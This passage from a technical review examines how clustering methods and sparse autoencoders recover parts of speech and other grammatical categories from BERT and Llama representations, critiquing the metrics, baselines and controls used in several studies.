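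For semantic roles, the classifier's groups were finer than the gold labels. With BERT, the label ARG0, which usually marks whoever performs an action, had a precision of 0.52 but a recall of only 0.17, so the classifier had divided it among many fairly uniform subclasses. Michael and colleagues find this reasonable because the meaning of these labels varies from verb to verb.

The α term rewards dividing any common label, which weakens the split as evidence. On a question about whether two phrases refer to the same thing, which has only one gold label, BERT still used 15.6 effective subclasses. The α term can't fully explain this, because the context-free vectors gave only 1.6 subclasses on the same question. The divisions evidently use contextual information, but it would take inspection to tell whether they follow finer roles or something simpler, such as distance from the verb.

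### Does the question create the groups?

Dalvi and colleagues object that relying on a task affects which concepts appear, so the concepts found may not reflect what is in the raw representations. This is clearly true of coverage, since training a classifier to recognise entities does not require it to separate adverbs of time from adverbs of manner. The classifier also learns how to weight BERT's layers and the words in a phrase, so it forms its groups in a space that training has already adapted to the task.

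But the question doesn't distinguish among the things that get a "yes". Both people and dates count as entities, so if the classifier separates them, the information must come from the vectors. Michael and colleagues describe their test as having "high specificity" but "low power", meaning that finding a category is strong evidence that the vectors encode it, while failing to find one is only weak evidence that they don't. They also see the choice of question as an advantage, because researchers can direct the search toward the properties that interest them.

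Asking the classifier whether a phrase is an entity might still favour some distinctions over others. Dates differ from ordinary noun phrases partly because they contain numbers, while people's names differ because they are names. Separate subclasses for the two may therefore make "yes" easier to predict, in which case the groups partly reflect the different ways of being an entity. One could test this by training the classifier on an unrelated question about the same phrases, such as whether they occur in the first half of a sentence. If people's names still had their own subclass, the entity question would not be responsible for it.

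### Training the space and the clusters together

*Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (Gupta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents SyntDEC, a method that compresses each word's vector and adjusts the compression until the words form tighter clusters.

It starts from the average of a word's vectors over all layers. A small network called an autoencoder compresses the 768 numbers to 75 and learns to rebuild the original from them. K-Means then supplies starting centres in the smaller space. From there, training alternates between two steps. The method first gives every word i a share in every cluster j, based on the distance dᵢⱼ between the word and the cluster's centre:

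qᵢⱼ = [1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)] / Σₖ [1 / (1 + dᵢₖ²)]

It then computes sharper target shares by squaring these, dividing by the cluster's total nⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ, and rescaling them to add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (qᵢⱼ² / nⱼ) / Σₖ (qᵢₖ² / nₖ)

Suppose a word's squared distances from two centres are 1 and 4. Its shares are 0.71 and 0.29, and if the clusters have equal totals, the targets are 0.86 and 0.14. Training adjusts the compression and the centres to bring the shares closer to the targets, so the word moves towards the nearer centre. Dividing by the cluster total nⱼ keeps large clusters from absorbing all the words.

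Gupta and colleagues found that this objective alone easily led to a useless solution with all words in one cluster. They therefore kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the loss, so that the compressed vectors had to preserve differences between words.

They tested the method on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with 45 part-of-speech tags, using vectors from multilingual BERT and exactly 45 clusters:

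| Method | Many-to-one accuracy (%) | V-measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| K-Means | 72.4 | – |
| Compression, then clustering | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| SyntDEC | 77.6 | 72.5 |
| SyntDEC with vectors for word endings | 79.5 | 73.9 |
| Best earlier specialised system | 80.8 | 74.1 |

Compression and joint training each account for about half of SyntDEC's improvement over K-Means. SyntDEC with word endings confused singular and plural nouns less often than K-Means did and handled numerals and personal pronouns better, but it still mixed up the narrow verb tags. On 12 broader tags in ten languages, SyntDEC averaged 75.7%, against 71.4% for the best earlier system. Clusters learned from English alone and applied to all ten languages averaged 73.9%, so the broad classes must lie in similar places across languages.

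Context adds less than these accuracies suggest. SyntDEC reached 66.9% on multilingual BERT's starting vectors alone, because many words nearly always have the same tag. Accuracy rose to 79.2% at layer 5 and fell to 71.9% at layer 12, while a supervised probe stayed accurate in the upper layers. This is further evidence that the upper layers retain parts of speech but no longer arrange words mainly by them.

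In a second task, Gupta and colleagues gave the method the correct boundaries of phrases and had it sort them into types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. Here the choice of vector mattered far more than the clustering method:

| Vector for a phrase | Method | Many-to-one accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of its words | K-Means | 48.6 | 39.9 |
| Average of its words | SyntDEC | 49.8 | 40.8 |
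| First and last words, end to end | Compression, then clustering | 76.6 | 61.2 |
| First and last words, end to end | SyntDEC | 79.6 | 64.0 |

Deep clustering barely improves on K-Means when both use averaged vectors. Gupta and colleagues suggest that averaging discards word order. A phrase's first word is also often a strong clue to its type, as *the* is for noun phrases and *in* is for prepositional phrases. The paper doesn't report how K-Means performs on the first-and-last vectors, where it might have come close to SyntDEC.

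### States linked into sequences

SyntDEC's basic version still treats each word separately, apart from the context already in its vector. Fu and Lapata (2022), in *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, also used the groups of neighbouring words. They learned 2,000 latent states, each with its own vector, and assigned one state to every subword in a sentence. If rₜ is BERT's vector at position t and s(zₜ) is the vector of the state chosen there, a whole sequence of states has this score:

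score = Σ rₜ · s(zₜ) + Σ s(zₜ₋₁) · s(zₜ)

The first sum measures how well the states fit their words, and the second measures how well neighbouring states fit each other. The model, a conditional random field, converts the score into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total of the exponentiated scores for all possible sequences. A second network learns to rebuild the sentence from the states and to predict each state from the ones before it. BERT stays fixed during training, and Fu and Lapata discard the second network afterwards.

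The second sum doesn't depend on word order. A dot product is the same in both directions, so it can favour putting the states for *to* and *buy* side by side but not *to* first. Order matters only in the second network, which works from left to right. The sum also favours staying in the same state, because among vectors of equal length, each has its highest dot product with itself. This may be why 19 of the 22 example transitions between content words in the paper's appendix go from a state to itself. Most states in these examples are topics, such as health or space flight.

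Transitions that involve function words look more grammatical. One pair of states joins *to* with *buy*, *sell* and *build*, another joins *free*, *willing* and *hard* with *to*, and a third covers passives such as *caused by* and *produced by*. In a plot of the network, the states for function words are often hubs linked to many others.

Fu and Lapata trained the states on newsgroup posts and used the same 90% match rule as Dalvi and colleagues. They compared BERT's last layer with its starting vectors and with a control that used fixed random state vectors. Each cell gives the number of matching states and their share of all word occurrences:

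| Labels | Random states | Starting vectors | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 392 (53.0%) | 673 (65.3%) | 804 (53.2%) |
| Dependency labels | 366 (52.4%) | 468 (53.8%) | 740 (42.6%) |
| CCG supertags | 241 (45.2%) | 450 (51.8%) | 583 (44.0%) |
| BERT ConceptNet | 334 (49.2%) | 275 (48.9%) | 628 (44.5%) |
| Named entities | 21 (1.1%) | 37 (2.1%) | 51 (0.8%) |
| No match | 1,159 (43.5%) | 1,253 (27.7%) | 1,069 (40.5%) |

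Learned states match a part of speech about twice as often as random ones, but the matching states cover almost the same share of the text in both cases. Fu and Lapata attribute the result for random states to the power of the second network. Another likely reason is that occurrences of a common word tend to share a state even when the states are random, so a few frequent words can account for half of the text. The number of matching states is therefore better evidence of learning than the share of text they cover.

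The last layer has more matching states than the starting vectors, but they cover less of the text. Function words partly explain this. In the starting vectors they are concentrated in a few states of their own, while in the last layer they are spread over most states and mixed with content words. The dollar sign, for example, moves from a state with *size* and *type* to one with *money*, *cost* and *pay*. The words in the new group are more closely related in meaning but fit a single part of speech less well.

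About 40% of the last-layer states match a part of speech, compared with 30% of the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found in the same layer of a similar BERT. This difference doesn't show that transitions help, because Fu and Lapata also kept function words, used different text and formed twice as many groups. Running their model without the second sum would have tested this properly.

Three annotators also judged 144 of the unmatched last-layer states and found only 22 (15%) uninterpretable. As with the word clouds in the BERT study, there was no control with random word lists.

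### How much supervision is hidden

All three methods use some information from people, although two of them use no labels in training:

| Method | What people supply | What the method assumes | Better than plain clustering at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent subclass learning | Yes-or-no labels and phrase boundaries; settings tuned on gold labels | Useful categories are subtypes of a "yes" | Probably types of entity and relations between words, but without a direct comparison |
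| SyntDEC | The number of tags; settings tuned on the 45-tag task; phrase boundaries in the second task | Each category forms a compact group in a smaller space | Noun tags, numerals and personal pronouns |
| Latent states | Settings and runs chosen for the most matches | Each subword has one state, and neighbouring states are related | Possibly phrase patterns around function words, but without a direct comparison |

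Using gold labels to choose settings is a milder form of supervision than training on them, but it can still inflate the results. *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2020) examines a similar problem in parsing. How much this supervision matters depends on whether the information it provides could have produced the result. Knowing that there are 45 tags doesn't reveal which words are plural nouns, and Gupta and colleagues gave K-Means the same number of clusters in their comparison. They also tuned SyntDEC only on the English 45-tag task, so tuning is unlikely to explain its gains in the other nine languages. Fu and Lapata's choice among runs made little difference, because the number of unmatched states varied by only about ten.

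Providing correct phrase boundaries helps a method much more, because finding where phrases begin and end is a substantial part of syntactic analysis. The 79.6% accuracy on phrase types therefore doesn't show that a method could discover phrases in plain text.

Plain clustering also involves such choices. Dalvi and colleagues removed closed-class words before clustering, which requires knowledge of grammar. Their objection to task labels is fair, but their method differs from using such labels only in degree.

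Newer methods still learn the groups, but have moved away from grammar. Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a codebook by learning a compression and a set of centres together, as SyntDEC does, but did not test it on grammar. *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) groups whole passages by what tends to come before and after them, and finds narrative modes and registers rather than word classes. Scoring the codebook against part-of-speech tags, with K-Means on the same vectors as a baseline, would show whether joint training still helps with grammar in a current decoder.

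## Sparse autoencoders and parts of speech

Clustering puts each token in one group, even though *dogs*, for example, is a noun, a plural and the name of an animal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few directions, called sparse features, out of a very large learned set, so it can represent all three properties at once. As with clustering, training uses no grammatical labels.

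### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a language model's vector x into a list of activations h, with one number per feature. The decoder uses these activations to compute x̂, an approximation of the original vector. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, the two steps are:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Training learns the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active with some positive strength. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises this loss:

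loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and pushes most activations to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. Training keeps every direction at length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

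For example, suppose that vectors have three coordinates, the autoencoder has four features, and the vector for *dogs* is (2, 1, 1.5):

| Feature | Direction | Score for *dogs* | Activation with ReLU, λ = 0.4 | Activation with TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Plural | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Animal | (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Verb | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

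The score is the dot product of the vector and the direction. In the ReLU version, the noun, plural and animal features are all active, and the decoder adds up their directions to get (1.8, 0.8, 1.3). The penalty makes the activations slightly too small, because reducing each by 0.2 adds 0.12 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.24 off the penalty.

The TopK variant doesn't need the penalty. It keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and minimises only the reconstruction error, so the activations don't shrink. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts from this variant because it is simple and works at large scale. However, k has to be large enough. With k = 2, the autoencoder drops the plural feature and rebuilds *dogs* as (2, 0, 1.5), which is the same as the vector for *dog* if *dog* differs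 only in number.

With two clusters, a clustering algorithm can group words by only one of these properties. Let *dog* be (2, 0, 1.5), *cars* (2, 1, 0) and *car* (2, 0, 0). Ward's criterion puts *dog* with *dogs* and *car* with *cars*, for a total spread of 1. Grouping singulars and plurals would give 2.25, so no cluster corresponds to "plural", but the autoencoder's plural feature is active on both *dogs* and *cars*. Representing ten independent yes-or-no properties also takes only ten features, while separating every combination takes 1,024 clusters.

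A sparse autoencoder that allows only one active feature per vector (k = 1) does much the same as clustering the vectors by direction. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, with unlimited features, such an autoencoder could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly without giving any insight into the model, for instance by having a separate feature for each vector. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

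### Splitting and absorption

The features in the example are the ones a linguist would pick, but training may not find them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that in an optimal solution, no feature is active only when another feature is active. An optimal solution therefore can't contain both a general noun feature and a plural feature that is active only on nouns. It could contain both if the plural feature were also active on words like *these* and *those*.

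In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrow ones in a larger autoencoder. In Dorrell's example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into separate features for its digits, letters and ASCII characters. Similarly, a noun feature might split into one for singular nouns and one for plural nouns, leaving no feature for nouns in general.

Feature absorption leaves a broad feature unexpectedly inactive on some of the cases it should cover. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that is active on 95% of these words but inactive on the rest, because other features have absorbed them.

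Determiners show why training favours this. Suppose that the vector of every determiner contains one unit of a direction d, and that *the* also contains one unit of a perpendicular direction t. Two features can rebuild the vector for *the* exactly in either of these ways:

| Directions of the two features | Features active on *the* | Total activation on *the* |
|---|---|---|
| d and t | both | 1 + 1 = 2 |
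| d and (d + t)/√2 | only the one for *the* | √2 = 1.41 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty, so training favors it. Under TopK, it frees one of the k places for another feature. The determiner feature is then active on *a* and *this* but not on *the*. If *the* makes up half of all determiners in a text, the feature misses half of them, even though the language model may represent all determiners alike.

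Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that language models lack hierarchies, because the training objective produces splitting whether or not they have them. His analysis covers an idealised autoencoder with an L1 penalty, so it doesn't apply exactly to every variant. It also predicts that autoencoders divide categories more finely as they get wider, so the number of features that correspond to "noun" depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

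Muchane and colleagues try to solve the problem by building the hierarchy into the network. Each general feature, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder for narrower ones, such as "corgi", which can be active only if "dog" is. Trained on a billion vectors from Gemma 2-2B, a decoder from Google, this version rebuilt them better than a standard TopK autoencoder. Their examples concern meaning, such as a marriage feature with divorce and engagement below it. Grammar might be harder, because only one narrower feature can be active under each general one. Under "noun", for example, *dogs* could activate "plural" or "animal" but not both, much as in clustering.

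### Finding the features for each tag

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (September 2026), by Alessandro Bondielli, Lucia Passaro and colleagues at the University of Pisa, is the most detailed study of how sparse features relate to a tagset. It examines whether each part of speech has its own feature.

The study uses the decoder Llama-3-8B and a ready-made sparse autoencoder for its layer 30, close to the output. The layer's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and the autoencoder has 131,072 features. The text is the GUM treebank, which has 252,284 tokens of annotated English in 14,353 sentences from sources such as news, legal texts and social media. Each token has one of the 17 tags of Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that works across languages. The tags are broad, so singular and plural nouns share a tag, though proper nouns have their own.

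When the model splits a word into subwords, Bondielli and colleagues represent the word by the vector of its first subword, because they think averaging the subword vectors could dilute the information about the word's category. This is a serious drawback in a decoder, where the vector for *corkscrew* is then the one for *c*, computed before the rest of the word is available. The problem mostly affects rare words, which are usually nouns, names, verbs or adjectives.

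The first of the analysis's four steps is to train a linear probe for each tag, which separates tokens with that tag, such as determiners, from all other tokens. The probe takes the activations of the sparse features as input. It also has an L1 penalty, this time on its weights, which makes most of them zero. The noun probe still uses 10,043 features, and the probe for coordinating conjunctions, such as *and*, uses 645.

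Next, they rank the features with positive weights in each probe, from largest weight to smallest. This ranking is only a rough guide to importance, because a feature whose activations are usually small needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

The third step is to calculate token coverage for the top k features:

Cov(k) = tokens of the category with at least one of the top k features active / all tokens of the category

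Finally, they find the smallest k for which coverage reaches 95%. Suppose a text has 100 determiners. The top feature is active on 55 of them, the second on 27 others and the third on 14 more. Coverage is 55% for k = 1, 82% for k = 2 and 96% for k = 3, so the smallest k for determiners is 3.

Token coverage has the opposite weakness to the match rule for clusters. A group of features can cover a whole category and still be active on many words outside it.

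### How many features a tag needs

The table below lists the tags by the number of features they need. The paper gives this number for only some tags, so the others are rounded products of two of its figures. "Distinctiveness" measures how rarely the feature groups for other tags are active on a tag's tokens, and its maximum is 1.

| Tag | Training tokens | Smallest k for 95% coverage | Coverage on unseen text (%) | Distinctiveness |
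|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 5,854 | 4 | 97.6 | 0.261 |
| Punctuation | 24,563 | 7 | 94.9 | 0.333 |
| Particle | 4,314 | 8 | 99.3 | 0.317 |
| Determiner | 14,307 | 11 | 97.7 | 0.350 |
| Numeral | 3,368 | 12 | 99.4 | 0.345 |
| Adposition (mainly prepositions) | 16,655 | 16 | 98.1 | 0.350 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 2,878 | 17 | 97.6 | 0.224 |
| Pronoun | 15,197 | 20 | 97.0 | 0.225 |
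| Symbol | 281 | 26 | 88.9 | 0.299 |
| Auxiliary | 9,682 | 28 | 95.2 | 0.301 |
| Noun | 29,289 | 34 | 94.9 | 0.336 |
| Interjection | 1,860 | 38 | 92.4 | 0.093 |
| Verb | 18,642 | 52 | 95.2 | 0.303 |
| Proper noun | 10,144 | 60 | 97.3 | 0.273 |
| Adverb | 8,556 | 72 | 96.0 | 0.217 |
| Adjective | 11,489 | 81 | 94.4 | 0.305 |
| Other | 331 | 82 | 72.7 | 0.122 |

Every tag needs more than one feature. Closed classes, which rarely gain new words, need between 4 and 28, and open classes between 34 and 81. Most of these groups of features cover nearly as large a share of tokens in unseen text from the same treebank, so they aren't just a product of the training sample. The clearest exception is the leftover tag "other", where coverage falls to 72.7% on unseen text. Its 82 features had only 331 training tokens to cover, about four each.

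The 17 groups add up to 568 features, 498 of them distinct, and 12% of the distinct features belong to more than one group. Bondielli and colleagues then trained a single classifier to predict all 17 tags from these 498 features, which make up under 0.4% of the autoencoder's features. Its accuracy was 0.87 in cross-validation and 0.89 on the test set, which they describe as comparable to using all the features.

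When they replaced some or all of the 498 with randomly chosen features, accuracy in cross-validation fell:

| Share of the original 498 features kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.49 |
| 0% | 0.24 |

The selected features contain much more information about parts of speech than random ones. But this test is easy to pass, because most features in an autoencoder of this size are active on very few tokens. A stricter test would compare the selected features with others that are active equally often.

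### How specific the groups are

Distinctiveness takes into account what token coverage leaves out. For a category c, it is:

D(c) = share of c's tokens on which c's own group is active / sum of the same shares for all 17 groups

If every group were equally likely to be active on every token, D would be 1/17, or about 0.06. The mean D over the 17 tags is 0.27, well above 0.06 but far from 1. The noun group is active on 94.9% of nouns, and D for nouns is 0.336, so an average of 0.949/0.336 = 2.8 groups are active on each noun. Almost ten are active on each interjection. The annotation may contribute to this, since *like*, *well* and *God* are tagged as interjections in some sentences and as other parts of speech in others.

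By this formula, a score of 1 means that no other group is active on the category's tokens. The paper interprets it as meaning that the group is active only on its own category, but the determiner group could be active on thousands of pronouns without lowering the score for determiners. To measure how specific the group is to determiners, one would calculate the share of determiners among the tokens that activate it.

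Bondielli and colleagues also tested the groups on simple sentences built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as *There is a dog*, *I see the dog* and *I walk*. They counted a tag as predicted if at least one feature in its group was active. Recall was 0.94, so the correct group was nearly always active, but precision was only 0.19. On average, therefore, about five groups were active per word, and at most one of them was correct.

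Part of the low precision comes from features that respond to the first word of a text, whatever it is. In *I saw the cute cat*, they are active on *I* and look like pronoun features. When the researchers put *1.* before the sentence, the features were active on the number instead. But this can't explain all of the false predictions, because even in sentences of five or six tokens precision never rises above 0.23.

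Other overlaps follow English grammar. Features for subordinating conjunctions are often active on prepositions, and words such as *after* and *since* can be either. Adjective features are often active on nouns, even in sentences without adjectives. Adding *loyal* to *There is a dog* activates more adjective features. The feature groups evidently respond to a mixture of word class, word form and context.

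### Does a small group reflect grammar?

Closed classes might need few features either because the model represents them as unified categories or because they contain few words. If the autoencoder has a separate feature for each common determiner, a handful will cover nearly all determiner tokens, and none of them needs to represent the category as a whole. Bondielli and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think the ordering mainly reflects how much the words in a category vary, not how abstractly the model represents it.

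The number of word forms can't be the whole explanation, though. Nouns surely have more forms than adverbs, but they need fewer than half as many features (34 compared with 72). The results from other layers are even harder to explain this way:

| Layer | Adpositions | Subordinating conjunctions | Nouns | Proper nouns | Mean distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 7 | 12 | 22 | 0.15 |
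| 15 | 35 | 51 | 38 | 47 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 16 | 17 | 34 | 60 | 0.27 |

The number of features needed for English prepositions falls from 71 to 16 across the layers. At layer 2, prepositions need about six times as many features as nouns, which reverses the usual order of open and closed classes. Bondielli and colleagues stress that the size of the combined feature set stays at around 500, but the order of individual tags changes.

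The low number for nouns at layer 2 probably doesn't mean that the model has an especially clear noun category there. Mean distinctiveness is only 0.15, so several groups are active on most tokens, and a dozen unspecific features could easily cover 95% of nouns. A small k is informative only if the features are also specific. Each layer also has its own autoencoder, so differences in training may account for some of the changes between layers.

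A random baseline for k would help separate the two explanations. One could take random sets of words with the same frequencies as *the*, *a*, *this* and the other determiners, and count how many features each set needs for 95% coverage. If the random sets also needed about 11, the small number for determiners would not be evidence about grammar.

The controls that Bondielli and colleagues did run concern the accuracy of the probes. They compared sparse features with the model's original vectors, and repeated the experiment with a random tag for each word type, as Hewitt and Liang had done. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones:

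| Input | Tags | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, layer 30 | real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse features, layer 30 | random | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Original vectors, layer 30 | real | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Original vectors, embedding layer | real | 0.88 | 0.78 |

(The text of the paper gives a macro-F1 of 0.97 for the sparse features, but the 0.78 in its table fits the gap of 34 to 37 points that it reports between real and random tags.)

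Bondielli and colleagues conclude from this gap that the identity of individual words plays only a minor role. The result for the embedding layer makes that doubtful. Embedding vectors contain no context, so a probe trained on them can only learn which subwords usually have which tag, yet it matches the sparse features on both measures.

Random tags are harder to predict partly because they ignore similarities between words. *Dog* and *cat* have similar vectors and nearly always the same real tag, so what a probe learns about one helps it tag the other. Their random tags usually differ, so the probe has to memorise each word separately. Similarity between word types could therefore produce much of the 34-point gap in accuracy without any information from the surrounding sentence.

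Context helps the probe on the original layer-30 vectors, which reaches 0.92. The sparse features may lose some of this contextual information, although two probes with the same average accuracy can make different errors. Testing only words with several possible tags would be more revealing. If different features are active on *drink* in *to drink* and *the drink*, they must reflect more than the word itself. The study found that verb and noun features overlap on such pairs.

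### Morphology and syntax in other studies

Most grammatical distinctions are narrower than a part of speech. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse features that correspond to 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. These include plural nouns, the past tense, relative clauses, politeness and metaphor. For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and minimally edited a copy of each to remove it, for example by changing the passive *is eaten* to *eats*. They ran the pairs through Llama-3.1-8B and used a sparse autoencoder at each of its 32 layers.

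Each feature has two scores. Sufficiency is how often the feature is active in the original sentence when it is inactive in the edited one. Necessity is how often it is inactive in the edited sentence when it is active in the original. Suppose that, across 50 sentence pairs, a feature is active in 40 originals and inactive in 45 edited sentences, and that both are true of 36 pairs. Its sufficiency is 36/45 = 0.80 and its necessity is 36/40 = 0.90. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.85. GPT-4o then checked the activation patterns of the ten highest-scoring features and picked out those that fitted the phenomenon.

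The average overall scores of the selected features were:

| Type of phenomenon | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Use in conversation | 0.79 | 0.70 |

These scores are probably too high. The same 50 pairs served both to pick the best features from a very large set and to score them, so some features will have done well by luck. Scoring them on new pairs would correct for this.

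The pairs also don't fully separate grammar from individual words. Changing *is eaten* to *eats* removes the word *is* as well as the passive, so a feature that responds only to *is* could get a perfect score. Testing the feature on sentences such as *she is tired*, which contain *is* but no passive, would show that it doesn't track the passive. Bondielli and colleagues' results for determiners also leave it unclear whether a feature represents a category or its most common word.

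Jing and colleagues found the main features for morphology and basic syntax in layers 0–2, complex constructions in layers 3–8, conversational functions in layers 8–15, and deeper meaning and figures of speech in layers 16–31. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a similar progression for German-specific features. Features in layers 2 and 5 respond mainly to stems and common endings, and those in layers 8 and 9 to function words and phrase boundaries. From layer 10 onwards, the feature descriptions include subordinate clauses and clauses that end with the verb. Italian-specific features also progress from word forms to syntactic roles across layers.

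This progression is compatible with the probe results for parts of speech, which are flat across layers, because the two concern different properties. A model can represent "noun" at every layer while features for subordinate clauses appear only later. But the German and Italian results rest on descriptions, in words, of what the features represent. Measuring token coverage for endings and clause types would allow a direct comparison with the part-of-speech study.

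Some features may combine a word with its role and fit no tagset. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that models represent a sentence by binding each word to a role, such as *chef* to "object". They report that autoencoders constructed from such pairs perform about as well as normally trained ones. A feature for *chef* as an object would be narrower than the noun tag, and no part-of-speech tag marks a word as an object.

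### How useful sparse features are in general

In the part-of-speech study, a probe on the original vectors beats one on the sparse features by four points. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

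For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the original vectors. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the best method for each task on validation data and tested it on separate data. They then checked whether results improved when sparse-feature probes were added to the options.

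With plenty of balanced training data, the sparse-feature probe was the chosen method in only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly reduced average performance. The features also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to help more in difficult conditions, where a ready-made set of meaningful features might make up for poor data. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, sparse-feature probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

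Bondielli and colleagues value sparse features because they break a vector into parts that researchers can examine separately. They don't claim that these features make better probes. Low accuracy would still be a concern, because an autoencoder that loses some information about word class gives an incomplete picture of how the model represents it.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a set of eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders, and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. The measures include how well a few features predict a known category and how much absorption occurs. Better reconstruction for a given number of active features did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which encourage some groups of features to be broad and others to be narrow, were slightly worse at reconstruction but had the best scores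 for absorption and for predicting categories from a few features. Their advantage in separating concepts grew with autoencoder size.

Reduced absorption should help features match grammatical categories. A determiner feature, for example, would miss fewer determiners. However, SAEBench measures absorption with the first letters of words, so the advantage may not extend to parts of speech.

Some of the benchmark's measures are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of them and concluded that researchers should stop using two, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. For both, researchers remove features and observe the effect on probes to measure how well an autoencoder separates concepts. In some settings, scores on these two measures got worse as the autoencoder was trained longer. Matryoshka autoencoders had done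 well on both, so that part of the evidence for them is now weaker. The audit did not cover the absorption measure.

The most reliable measure was a later addition to SAEBench that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. On one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a single feature per task gave an average accuracy of 76.3%, and five features gave 80.0%. Repeating the evaluation with different random seeds barely changed these figures. Even this measure did not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders, and on several other measures, which of four variants scored best depended on the random seed used in training.

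The part-of-speech study used one model and one autoencoder per layer. At layer 30, the difference between 4 features for coordinating conjunctions and 81 for adjectives is probably too large to be due to chance in training, but the difference between 11 for determiners and 16 for adpositions might be due to chance. Repeating the analysis with several autoencoders of the same size, trained from different seeds, would show how much these counts vary, and using larger autoencoders would show how much they depend on feature splitting.

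## Testing whether the model uses the concepts

Suppose a cluster contains only plural nouns, including *keys*, and the model continues *The keys on the table* with *are* and not *is*. The cluster shows that the vectors of plural nouns lie close together, but it doesn't show that this grouping led the model to produce *are*. The later layers that determine the verb may depend on other information in those vectors, or on other words. Sparse features and probes have the same limitation. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* notes that recovering a category from the vectors doesn't imply that the model uses it.

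To find out how much of a match comes from the text and the method, researchers can look for the same concepts in an untrained network or repeat the method with a different random start. They can also change a concept inside a trained model and see whether the output changes. Most of the recent evidence from such tests concerns sparse features rather than clusters.

### Networks that have learned nothing

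Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open decoders. They also trained them on three random versions of these models. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained input and output embeddings and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every occurrence of a subword a new random input vector, so the vectors for two occurrences of *the* had nothing in common.

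For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation based on the words that activated the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The difference between the trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models.

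Random networks can have features that are easy to explain because they assign the same starting vector to every occurrence of *the*. The random layers mix in some context but preserve much of what these occurrences share, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is accurately explained as "the word *the*". Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to be active on only one or a few subwords at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of subwords. The explanation scores don't measure this difference, so the result doesn't mean that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model.

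A smaller comparison in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Its autoencoders accounted for about the same share of the variation in Pythia-70m's vectors before the model was trained as after.

These results matter for matches with grammatical categories because a concept for a single word, such as *the* or *Tuesday*, can match a category but could also appear in a random network.

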